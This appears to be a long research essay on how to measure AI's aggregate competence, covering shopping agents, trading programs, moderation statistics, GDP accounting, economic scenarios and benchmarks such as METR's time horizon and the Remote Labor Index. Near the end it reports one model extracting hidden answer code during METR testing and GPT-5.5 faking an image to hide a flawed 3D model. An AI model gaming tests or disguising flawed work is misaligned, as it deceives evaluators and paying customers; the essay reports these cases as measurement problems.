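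A test by the advertising agency Dentsu found a different set of obstacles. Dentsu gave a credit card to two personal agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dot, and sent them to four large US retailers. According to Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access*, the agents placed 22 orders worth $1,845.64. But one retailer blocked all 158 of their requests, another let through three of nearly 150, and the bank flagged four payments as possible fraud, which a person then had to clear. Muse also considered only one brand in most of the tasks where Dentsu had not named one.

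Amazon has blocked Muse from its site. One likely reason, unrelated to how well Muse shops, is that retailers earn high margins from advertising, which influences agents less than people (Marketplace, *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works*, 2026). JPMorgan Chase has banned outside agents from logging in to accounts with customers' passwords. Wells Fargo, under terms that took effect on 24 November, makes customers responsible for what their authorised agents do. Customers who have to pay for an agent's mistakes have a good reason to do their own shopping, even if the agent rarely makes any.

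Survey estimates of trust vary widely with the question asked. PYMNTS found that 6% of consumers would let an agent make a purchase on its own. In Visa's survey, 23% trusted generative AI to make payments for them, and in one by the identity-management company Okta, 31% were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it. These figures are all well above agents' actual share of purchases, so distrust can't fully explain why that share is so low. Distrust is also partly a judgement about agents' ability, and mistakes like the unwanted hotel may justify it.

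The rest of the payment system isn't ready for agents either. The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways* describes a test of OpenAI's Instant Checkout by Riskified, which sells fraud prevention. The orders lacked about a third of the data that fraud-detection models normally use, and some that a good system would have declined went through.

The tiny share of completed purchases is therefore poor evidence that AI can't shop. Inferring competence from a sudden rise would be equally risky, because agents' share of purchases could jump if Amazon gave Muse access next November, even if Muse hadn't improved.

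Many of the purchases that agents complete still need a person's approval. According to MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched on 13 November, asks the user to confirm every transaction, and Walmart's planned profiles for agents do the same by default. Walmart customers can instead let an agent spend up to a limit, such as $50 or $200. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* says that Link's users can also review each request. The $20 million may therefore include very little of the unsupervised spending that Kulveit and colleagues proposed to track.

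### Half the trades, with narrow skill

Shopping agents can do many things but have a tiny share of the market, while much simpler programs have long had a very large share of stock trading. In January 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) noted in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* that high-frequency trading, in which firms' programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, was typically estimated at 50% or more of the volume in US shares. Those programs could quote prices, spot small differences between markets and cancel orders quickly, but they could not choose a product for a shopper. Their share was evidence that they were faster and had a cost advantage over human traders at one narrow job, not that they could do a wide range of tasks.

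Trading volume also exaggerated the importance of trading programs as buyers, because a program that buys a share and sells it a second later adds to volume twice and ends up owning nothing. This became clear in the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, which the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the futures regulator, reconstructed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

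That afternoon, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all those traded, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster. Share indices that were already down more than 4% on the day lost another 5% to 6% within minutes. The futures began to recover after an automatic safeguard stopped trading in them for five seconds.

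Some dispute that the large sale set off the crash. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulation that contributed to it, and he pleaded guilty to placing orders he intended to cancel. But according to the regulators, the selling program did what its user had asked, including keeping to the 9% target. It would have passed a test run on it alone, just as the wholesaler's pricing and purchasing systems passed their vendors' tests.

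### Decisions about posts and benefits

Purchases and trades leave a record of payment, but most decisions leave no public record, and very few are labeled with who or what made them. Content moderation in the European Union is an exception. Under the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest online platforms must send the European Commission a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict a user's content. The Commission publishes these statements in its DSA Transparency Database. Each one records whether software found the content and whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or not automated.

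*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 156 million statements from the database's first months. The platforms detected and decided most cases automatically, but X reported using no automation. TikTok made over 350 times as many decisions per user as X.

With differences that large, a combined share mostly reflects the platform that restricts the most content. If one platform reports a million decisions, 90% of them automated, and another reports 10,000, none automated, the automated share of all decisions is 89%, although the average of the two platforms' shares is 45%.

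The platforms also label their own decisions. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared the database with the platforms' separate transparency reports and found that a remarkable fraction of the data was inconsistent, with X the worst case. The database also omits decisions to leave something up, which are far more numerous and mostly made by software, presumably. It doesn't show whether a decision was correct.

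Someone has to review automated decisions to find out whether they were right. Michigan's unemployment agency did this for MiDAS, a system it used to detect fraud in claims for unemployment benefit. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS issued many fraud findings without any staff involvement. The agency could then demand the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount. It later reviewed nearly 63,000 fraud findings from this period and concluded that 85% of the roughly 40,000 fully automated ones were wrong, compared with 44% of the roughly 22,600 that had some staff involvement.

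MiDAS followed fixed rules and was not AI in the sense of today's language models, but it is a serious counterexample to the assumption that organisations stop using systems that work badly. The agency used it for almost two years because its mistakes hurt claimants, not the agency. A wholesaler runs out of stock if its purchasing system fails, whereas an agency with a failing fraud system can collect penalties until it is sued. When the harm from errors falls on others, a high and stable share of automated decisions is weak evidence that the system works.

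### Does anyone count major corporate decisions?

Nobody appears to measure the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. The closest thing to a company-wide count is probably the "Agentic Work Unit", which Salesforce (2026) uses to count the work of AI agents on its platform. It reported 7.2 billion units for the quarter that ended on 31 October, almost half of the 15.2 billion since it began counting. Some of that growth may be because the total now includes two more products, Fin and Qualified. More importantly, almost all of these units must be very small pieces of work, so the total would look much the same whether an AI system or the board decided to close a factory.

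Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions. This is a better model for such a measure because it separates choosing what to do from doing it. It would be hard to apply to boardrooms, because minutes are private and record what directors approved rather than where the idea came from. If an AI system recommends buying a competitor and the directors agree, AI's share of that decision is 0% if we count who approved it and 100% if we count who recommended it. AI would also have influenced the decision if an analyst had used a chatbot to check one paragraph of the proposal.

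### Weighting decisions by their stakes

Behind every share in this section is a choice of weights:

AI share = Σ *w* over AI's decisions ÷ Σ *w* over all decisions

*w* is 1 for every decision in a share by count, and the money spent in a share by value. To account for stakes, *w* could be the loss that would result if the decision were wrong.

Of the wholesaler's 1,000 monthly orders, the AI system places 900, at an average of £200, and staff place 100, at an average of £9,000. Suppose the supplier will take back any of the routine AI orders for a £10 fee, but nobody will take back the staff's orders because the goods are made to specification. Now suppose one of the 900 AI orders is for £200 worth of pressure-cooker valves, and a bad batch would cost £1 million in injuries and recalls.

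| Weight | AI's orders | Staff's orders | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Value | £180,000 | £900,000 | 17% |
| Loss if wrong | £9,000 | £900,000 | 1% |
| Loss if wrong, including the valves | £1,008,990 | £900,000 | 53% |

One order out of 1,000 moves the share from 1% to 53%, and nobody could identify that order from its price. A share by value therefore can't substitute for a share by stakes. A stakes-weighted share would also be hard to publish every quarter, because someone would have to estimate the losses from mistakes that mostly never happen. It would still be more informative about aggregate competence than a count, because people have a strong reason to check that a system is reliable before they let it make decisions that could lead to large losses, provided that they, unlike the Michigan agency, would bear those losses.

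Adding up losses one decision at a time also assumes that mistakes are independent. If the purchasing system misreads the stock record, it gets hundreds of orders wrong at once, and the firm loses its customers as well as £10 an order. MiDAS made the same kinds of mistake tens of thousands of times. Most of the harm followed from one human decision, to let the software find people guilty without a member of staff looking at the case, but a count of decisions would include that one only once, alongside about 40,000 made by MiDAS.

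## Would AI's share of economic output rise as AI became more competent?

Code, purchases and decisions are hard to add together, but GDP measures everything the economy produces in one unit, money. AI's share of GDP, one of the three economic quantities that Kulveit and colleagues propose to track, would be simpler than a separate share for each activity. But it also depends on prices. If AI improves mainly by getting cheaper, its share of output can fall even as it does more of the work.

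### What national accounts record

GDP is the sum of every producer's value added, meaning its sales minus what it bought from other producers. Suppose the wholesaler sells goods for £1,300,000 in a month, having paid its suppliers £1,080,000 and its AI vendors £2,000. Its value added is £218,000. The vendors count the £2,000 as sales and subtract what they paid for computing to get their own value added. No accounts show how much of the £218,000 came from the wholesaler's use of AI.

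AI enters the national accounts in three places, none of which measures the output AI itself produces. The first is sales of AI services, such as subscriptions and API fees. The second is investment, including data centres, which count as the output of construction firms and equipment makers in the year they build them, before the centres handle any requests. The third is the output of firms that use AI, where AI's contribution is mixed with everything else those firms do.

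In *Making AI Count*, a draft chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) explain why even the first of these figures is incomplete. The 2025 edition of the international standard for national accounts treats AI as a distinct type of software, but existing surveys usually group firms' purchases of AI services with other software services. Much of the AI people use is built into search engines or office programs, and much of it is free. In 2025, about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's estimated 400 million weekly users, roughly 4%, paid for the standard subscription.

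Better AI can reduce measured output. When a family pays a solicitor £500 to draft a will, the £500 counts as consumption. If a free chatbot drafts an equally good will instead, GDP is lower until the family spends the money on something else and the solicitor finds other work. Statisticians also often value government services at what they cost to provide, so an office that uses AI to handle the same claims at half the cost can appear to produce less.

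### Three definitions and a rough figure

An AI share of GDP could mean at least three things:

- The value added of AI companies. This leaves out AI that a bank builds for itself. It could also be negative for a developer with excellent models, if the developer spends more on rented computing than it earns and the accounts do not credit it with investment in its own models.
- Spending on AI services. This is easier to understand, but it leaves out free use, and part of the money passes straight through to chip makers and power companies.
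- The output of automated tasks. This is closest to what Kulveit and colleagues seem to want, but someone has to put a price on the tasks.

AI's measured share of output depends heavily on the price used to value its work. If the wholesaler's three AI systems replaced staff who cost £30,000 a month, their work equals about 14% of the firm's value added when valued at the old wages, and 0.9% when valued at what the firm now pays for it.

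We can calculate a rough figure for the third definition from estimates in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic Institute working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026). The paper estimates that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the tasks people did before AI, weighted by pay, and that people used AI 10% of the times they did one of those tasks. AI was therefore involved in 0.14 × 0.10 = 1.4% of human work. If half of that use is automation, as in Claude's chat data, AI did 0.7% of the work outright. Labour earns about 60% of national income, so the automated work was worth about 0.4% of GDP at pre-AI wages. For the US economy, which Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts at just over $30 trillion, that is roughly $125 billion a year.

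The 10% is the weakest number here. Korinek and colleagues start from Census Bureau data for late 2025, when 18% of US firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI. They choose a lower figure because these firms use AI for few tasks, and only some of the time. Reducing the figure is sensible, but the size of the reduction is a judgement. If we used 32% instead, AI's share of GDP would be 1.3%. The 14% is average observed exposure, which is calculated from Claude's usage records and has all the problems of that measure.

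### Why cheaper AI can have a smaller share

Economists often describe production with a function in which one input can partly replace another. With *A* for the amount of AI work and *H* for the amount of human work, output is

*Y* = [*a*·*A*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−*a*)·*H*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight *a* reflects how important AI's work is in production, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which earlier sections applied to a teacher's day and to software releases. A firm that wants to produce at the lowest cost uses the two inputs in the ratio

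*A*/*H* = (*a*/(1−*a*))^σ · (*p*_AI/*p*_H)^(−σ)

where *p*_AI and *p*_H are their prices. Multiplying both sides by *p*_AI/*p*_H gives spending on AI relative to spending on human labour:

spending ratio = (*a*/(1−*a*))^σ · (*p*_AI/*p*_H)^(1−σ)

When AI's relative price falls by 1%, the firm uses about σ% more AI for each hour of human work. If σ is below 1, the extra use doesn't make up for the lower price, so AI's share of spending falls. If σ is above 1, the extra use more than makes up for the lower price, so the share rises. If σ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the share stays the same.

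Suppose a firm spends £1,000 a month on AI and £1,000 on staff, with equal weights and prices for the two. The price of AI then falls to a hundredth of its original level, while staff pay rates and the firm's output stay the same.

| | Spending on AI | Spending on staff | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | £1,000 | £1,000 | £2,000 | 50% |
| After, σ = 0.5 | £55 | £550 | £605 | 9% |
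| After, σ = 1 | £100 | £100 | £200 | 50% |
| After, σ = 2 | £39.20 | £0.40 | £39.60 | 99% |

At σ = 0.5, the firm uses 5.5 times as much AI as before, needs little more than half as much human work, and cuts its costs by 70%. AI's share falls from 50% to 9% even though AI has become more useful. At σ = 2, the firm needs almost no human work after the same improvement.

A low σ usually reflects tasks that only people can do. However good and cheap the wholesaler's forecasts become, someone still has to unload the lorries. Even if AI were free, the firm in the example would still spend £500, all of it on staff. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such tasks weak links and shows that when σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if machines do some tasks in unlimited quantities.

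Computers are a precedent for a technology improving greatly without its share of economic output rising much. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now gives us 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In Jones's slides from a February 2026 talk, computers' share of value added stays at a few percent from 1985 onwards, which he attributes to rapidly falling prices.

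AI can also improve by learning to do tasks that used to need people, which raises its weight and therefore its share. In the example with σ = 0.5, AI's share returns to 50% once it has taken over enough work to account for 91% of spending at the old, equal prices. AI would then do nine tenths of the work instead of half, at a hundredth of the original price, but its share of spending would be the same. Slow failure may require both breadth and a cost advantage, so an indicator on which the two can cancel out is a poor measure of aggregate competence.

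### Is σ above or below 1?

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution that economists use for AI are below 1, but few directly measure how easily today's AI can replace human work across the whole economy.

Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. They took it from earlier work on automation, which relied on an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and they acknowledge that other estimates go above 1. Jones and Tonetti cite 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour in general. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for AI and human effort specifically, but only in software.

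*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, uses economy-wide data to estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.89 between AI hardware and a combination of skilled workers and other equipment. National accounts have no separate series for AI capital, so Luduvice and Pinheiro built one from chip prices and performance. After adjusting for quality, they found that AI hardware became 97% cheaper between 2013 and 2024, while the US stock grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. AI's weight in their production function is still only about 2.4%. If that weight didn't change, a 97% fall in price would by itself reduce relative spending on AI by about a third with σ = 0.89, and by over 80% with σ = 0.5.

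An elasticity of 0.89 is close enough to 1 that a modest error could reverse the sign of the effect. The data also end before most firms had AI agents, and a fall in the price of chips is different from a fall in the cost of office tasks.

σ may not stay the same either. In *AI and Scale* (2026), a model of computer vision, the elasticity between labour and AI starts above 1 and falls below it as automation spreads. Labour's share of income consequently falls at first and then recovers. If AI in general followed this pattern, its share of output would peak and then decline, and we could easily mistake the decline for AI losing ground.

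The disagreement matters most in the long run. Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures. If machines eventually take over every task, capital's share of income rises to 100% and growth explodes. If people keep a small set of tasks forever, labour's share rises to 100%, even though machines do nearly everything else. In the third future, the shares stay constant. Output per person is very similar in all three for the next 75 years. The paper is a very preliminary draft that relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how much past work machines took over, so its numbers may change, but the opposite long-run outcomes for capital and labour follow from the theory.

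The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) disputes how much weak links will hold growth back. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers, and suggests that the difference comes from beliefs about how general-purpose AI will be. If AI can do whatever task is the bottleneck, a low σ won't protect labour's share for long.

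A low AI share of GDP could therefore mean that AI is incompetent, or that it is so good and cheap that nearly all the money goes to the few things it can't do. In the second case, people are still paid because their work is needed. The share may therefore be more useful for judging whether the economy still depends on people, which was Kulveit and colleagues' original question, than for measuring AI competence.

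### The Korinek scenarios

Korinek and colleagues use their model to estimate how the US economy would look by 2030 under different assumptions about AI. They divide workers into two groups and assume AI can affect only the tasks of the cognitive group, the 62% of workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs. Each scenario specifies which tasks AI affects, how often people use it for them, how much cheaper it makes them, how much of that use is automation, and how many new tasks it creates for people. The model then calculates output, wages and the number of displaced workers still looking for jobs.

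| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects, as a share of human work before AI | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost with AI, relative to the cost without it | 74% | 64% | 45% |
| Automation, as a share of AI use | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Automated tasks' share of GDP | 1% | 4% | 12% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
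| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The model's spending formula, with σ = 0.5, gives the automated tasks' share of GDP. In the extreme scenario, this share is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × √0.45, or about 11%, and a higher return on capital raises it to 12%. AI's share rises from one scenario to the next because AI takes over many more tasks while costs fall only moderately. If AI cut the cost of each automated task to a hundredth of its original level and the extreme scenario were otherwise unchanged, the share would be below 2%.

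Capital's share of income, which national accounts do report, isn't a good substitute. In the extreme scenario it rises by about 15 percentage points, but only 12 of those points come from spending on automated tasks. The other three go to owners of capital unrelated to AI, such as warehouses, because capital in general has become scarcer.

In the model, output data also can't separate competence from reliance, because the equations use only the product of the share of tasks AI affects and the rate at which people use it for them. AI is involved in 12% of all human work if it affects 30% of tasks and people use it 40% of the time, or if it affects 60% of tasks and people use it 20% of the time. All else equal, both economies have the same GDP, wages and unemployment, although the second has far more unused capability. Korinek told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact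 the U.S. economy* (2026) that amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. People worried about slow failure therefore have reason to look beyond economic impact.

The scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues assign them no probabilities. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose median answers implied something close to the substantial scenario. But opinions varied widely. About 30% expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time those tasks take.

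A more serious objection is that the model leaves out demand. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that workers who lose their incomes buy less, which could cause further damage. This could matter a lot in the extreme scenario, which combines 15% growth with 12% unemployment. Anthropic also lists criticisms from economists who reviewed a draft. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, some considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data.

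We can't tell from current data which path we are on, because the scenarios hardly diverge before 2028. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think that the path could become clear in the next year or two, but that unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

### Profits, adoption and productivity

Profits are a bad test of whether AI does useful work for firms. If the wholesaler and all its competitors save £30,000 a month with AI, competition will push their prices down until customers get most of the savings. Their profits would then be flat because AI had helped all of them. We would also expect flat profits if AI were useless, or if the firms spent the savings on paying for it.

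The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. Because the question was the same both times, this is good evidence that AI is spreading, but it measures reliance only crudely. A firm with one chatbot subscription counts as much as one that has automated its purchasing, and a firm's answer stays the same however much its use grows after it installs its first system. The result also depends on who counts as the user. In late 2025, 18% of firms said they used AI, but workers at 23% of firms used generative AI in their own tasks.

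British surveys from 2023 and 2024, which Coyle and Poquiz compare, found that 19% to 20% of firms were using or testing AI. Over half said AI was not applicable to them. Some of the firms that said this have probably changed their minds since, perhaps without any change in what AI could do for them.

Productivity statistics are closer to what we want, since they compare output with the labour and capital that went into it. The part of growth that more labour and capital can't explain is called total factor productivity, and AI's contribution should be somewhere in it, along with everything else that makes firms more efficient. In the Korinek model, AI's contribution so far is approximately

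0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × (0.30 to 0.45) = 0.25% to 0.4%

The last factor is the productivity gain, measured in logarithms, from using AI for a task. This is the total gain since 2024, whereas total factor productivity normally grows by about 1% every year. Revisions, recessions and changes in energy prices could easily hide an effect this small. An effect as large as Anthropic's adjusted estimate from usage records, roughly one percentage point of growth a year, would be much easier to see, but that estimate describes what widespread use could add over a decade.

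### Could official statistics do better?

Coyle and Poquiz argue that statistical agencies should start by finding out which AI services firms buy, using administrative or transaction data. Existing surveys mostly record whether a firm has adopted AI, not how much it uses or for what. With purchase data, statisticians could treat AI services as an input to each industry, as they already do with steel or legal advice, and check whether the industries that buy the most become more productive.

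This is feasible with private payment records. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) uses data on what firms spend on AI tools and on workers hired through online marketplaces to study how far AI spending replaces spending on these workers. If such data showed a firm spending £1,000 less on freelancers and £30 more on AI, we would learn much more from both figures than from the £30 alone.

Spending data would still need a price index. In the production function example with σ = 0.5, the firm's spending on AI fell from £1,000 to £55 while the amount of AI work it bought increased 5.5 times. Statisticians can calculate that increase from the spending data only if they know how much the price of comparable AI work has fallen. Luduvice and Pinheiro could do this for chips because manufacturers publish their specifications. A contract review has no such specifications, and AI services often improve without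 any change in price.

Purchases also would not reveal how firms had reorganised themselves around AI. Coyle and Poquiz compare this to the arrival of steam power. Tables of inputs and outputs, had they existed, would have shown more steam engines going into the cotton industry and more cotton coming out, but not the factory system. Seeing that would have required counting factories and urban textile workers. Coyle and Poquiz suggest that agencies collect data on how people spend their time at work, ask about tasks in labour force surveys, and audit firms' workflows.

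The most useful of these for measuring aggregate competence would probably be a workflow audit that recorded which jobs a firm now leaves entirely to AI, how often a person has to step in, and what the mistakes cost. *The Agentic Economy* lists delegated tasks, the cost of model errors and human overrides among the data needed to study AI's economic effects properly, and says that they are not yet available globally. An agency could collect these data from a sample of firms without first deciding what share of GDP belongs to AI.

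## Do economy-level indicators track the relevant competence better than benchmarks of single models?

No statistical agency audits workflows on that scale yet, so we have to choose between the existing economic data and tests of single models. Economic data tend to understate competence because they omit unused capability, while benchmarks tend to overstate it because most consist of tasks that are tidier than real work.

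### The case for each

Economic data cover whole AI systems at work, and nobody has to write a test for each task. Buyers also lose money when these systems make mistakes, so they have more reason than vendors to judge the systems honestly.

Benchmarks work like experiments, in that testers give every model the same tasks under the same conditions. A change in the mix of customers can alter Claude's usage data, but it can't raise a benchmark score. No colleague corrects the output before it is graded. Testing can also start before anyone relies on a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the data included test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. Purchase records and business surveys couldn't have revealed what those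 models could do, because Anthropic hadn't sold the models to anyone.

In slides for a World Bank conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pairs benchmarks with the invention of AI methods, studies of productivity gains with products, surveys with early adoption, and economic indicators with the last stage, when organisations and laws adapt. Slow failure would happen in that last stage, which is a reason to prefer economic indicators, but a warning from them would also come latest.

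### What can we infer from use?

The wholesaler's decision to use AI for a task depends on more than how often the AI succeeds. Suppose a clerk charges *w* = £40 to prepare a customs form. An AI attempt costs *c* = £2 and checking it costs *k* = £6. If the attempt is wrong, the clerk does the form from scratch. With *p* as the AI's success rate, using it saves money if

*c* + *k* + (1 − *p*)·*w* < *w*, which means *p* > (*c* + *k*)/*w*

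The threshold here is 8/40, or 20%. The firm can sensibly use an AI that fails almost four times in five, so its decision to use one is very weak evidence of the AI's ability. The threshold can be very different in other circumstances.

| Situation | AI saves money if its success rate is above |
|---|---|
| As described | 20% |
| An attempt costs £0.40 instead of £2 | 16% |
| The clerk can repair any bad draft for £5 | 0% |
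| The law requires a £45 check by a licensed agent | No rate is high enough |
| Nobody checks, and each wrong form costs the firm £400 | 90.5% |
| Nobody checks, and each wrong form costs someone else £400 | 0% |

Price, human correction of AI's errors, and law can therefore all change how much firms use AI while its ability stays the same. Trust matters too, because the owner acts on her estimate of AI's success rate. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a record METR result is unlikely to persuade American companies to delegate more. Blocked access can prevent use regardless of these other factors, as it did when retailers blocked shopping agents.

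Payment for AI is therefore strong evidence of its competence only in the fifth situation, where people use AI without checking it and bear the losses themselves. Their continued use is good evidence of a high success rate. Most of the usage, adoption and spending figures don't separate this kind of use from the rest.

### METR's time horizon

A benchmark estimates the success rate directly. METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), expresses it as a length of task. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of their successful completion times as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

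*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *b* is the steepness of the curve, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent should succeed half the time.

The length of task an agent can handle falls sharply as the required reliability rises. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, a value chosen for convenience rather than measured, the agent reaches 80% success on 3-hour tasks, 90% on 80-minute tasks and 99% on 7-minute tasks. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons, so an owner who needs 90.5% reliability has to extrapolate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

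Users may do better than a model's average success rate suggests if they can learn which tasks suit it. METR estimated that GPT-5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that could identify the first third could get nearly perfect work from a model that scores about 50% on tasks of this length. Firms constantly search for such tasks, and their success in finding them is part of aggregate competence that an average score doesn't measure.

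By 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do, which it needs to set an upper limit on its estimate of a model's ability. It estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

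Cheating caused a separate problem in June. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) found that the model exploited flaws in the test more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. A customer paying for a working program would also want to know about this behaviour, but might not discover it until the program failed.

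METR published new results in November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

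Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the original benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He objects to its small, biased sample of people and quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. Software scores every task, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none involves interacting with other autonomous agents. The sampling problem may matter less for the trend than for the level, because if people took twice as long on every task, every horizon would double but the growth rate would stay the same. The absence of other agents is a more serious problem for measuring aggregate competence, because without them a rising horizon is no evidence of better coordination.

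### Which work do benchmarks neglect?

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to the O\*NET database. A language model classified a sample of about 10,000 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks. Two people checked 90 of the classifications and agreed with about nine in ten.

Computer and mathematical work dominates the benchmarks, although it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. The benchmarks also include little other desk work, so the difficulty of putting physical work in a software test doesn't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples they mapped. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers favour work that is easy to specify and check.

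The benchmarks also concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and largely leave out interacting with other people. In the available test runs, agents were better at self-contained work than at coordinating with others. Success also dropped sharply as tasks needed more steps, even in software engineering. Together the 43 benchmarks cover 85% of the skill categories, by a generous count in which a single example is enough to cover a category.

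Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it is a mistake to weight a general benchmark by GDP or by O\*NET occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors, such as chip design and finance, so their benchmark covers those sectors and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. Choosing sectors this way is reasonable for tracking the most valuable uses of AI. But government is a serious omission for tracking slow failure, because the accounts by Christiano and by Kulveit and colleagues both depend on what happens to the state.

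### Tests built from paid work

Some newer tests combine the controlled conditions of a benchmark with tasks from paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI test whose tasks were written by professionals, with an average of 14 years' experience, from their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and experts judge the results. When the test launched, the best models' work was already approaching the experts' in quality. Of the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, GDPval covers the widest range of human work.

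The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), published the same month, gave almost the opposite impression. It uses complete projects that freelancers had already sold on Upwork, such as animations, floor plans and data analyses. Scale Labs lists 240 projects from 358 freelancers, with a median human completion time of 11.5 hours. People compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The best agent met this standard on only 2.5% of the projects.

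Differences in the tasks could explain much of this contrast. The index's developers say that GDPval covers kinds of work common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration, whereas a freelance project can require the agent to operate 3D software and deliver several files that fit together. "Economically valuable work" therefore includes both tasks on which late-2025 models nearly matched experts and tasks on which they almost always failed.

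Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen since then. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports scores of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The evaluators had evaluated Fable 5 on only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, so law and access can interfere with benchmarks too. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6%.

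Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour METR horizon, completed 4.17% of these projects. Even if its true horizon were 5 hours, the bottom of METR's range, the curve with *b* = 1 would predict about 30% success on 11.5-hour software tasks. Software and architecture tasks of the same length are evidently not equally hard for the model, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

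On the index, AI judges ranked the new models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that people did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a flawed 3D model, and a judge had to open the model to notice. This is a good reason to distrust the success rates that Claude assigns to its own conversations, although most of those conversations are easier to grade than architecture projects.

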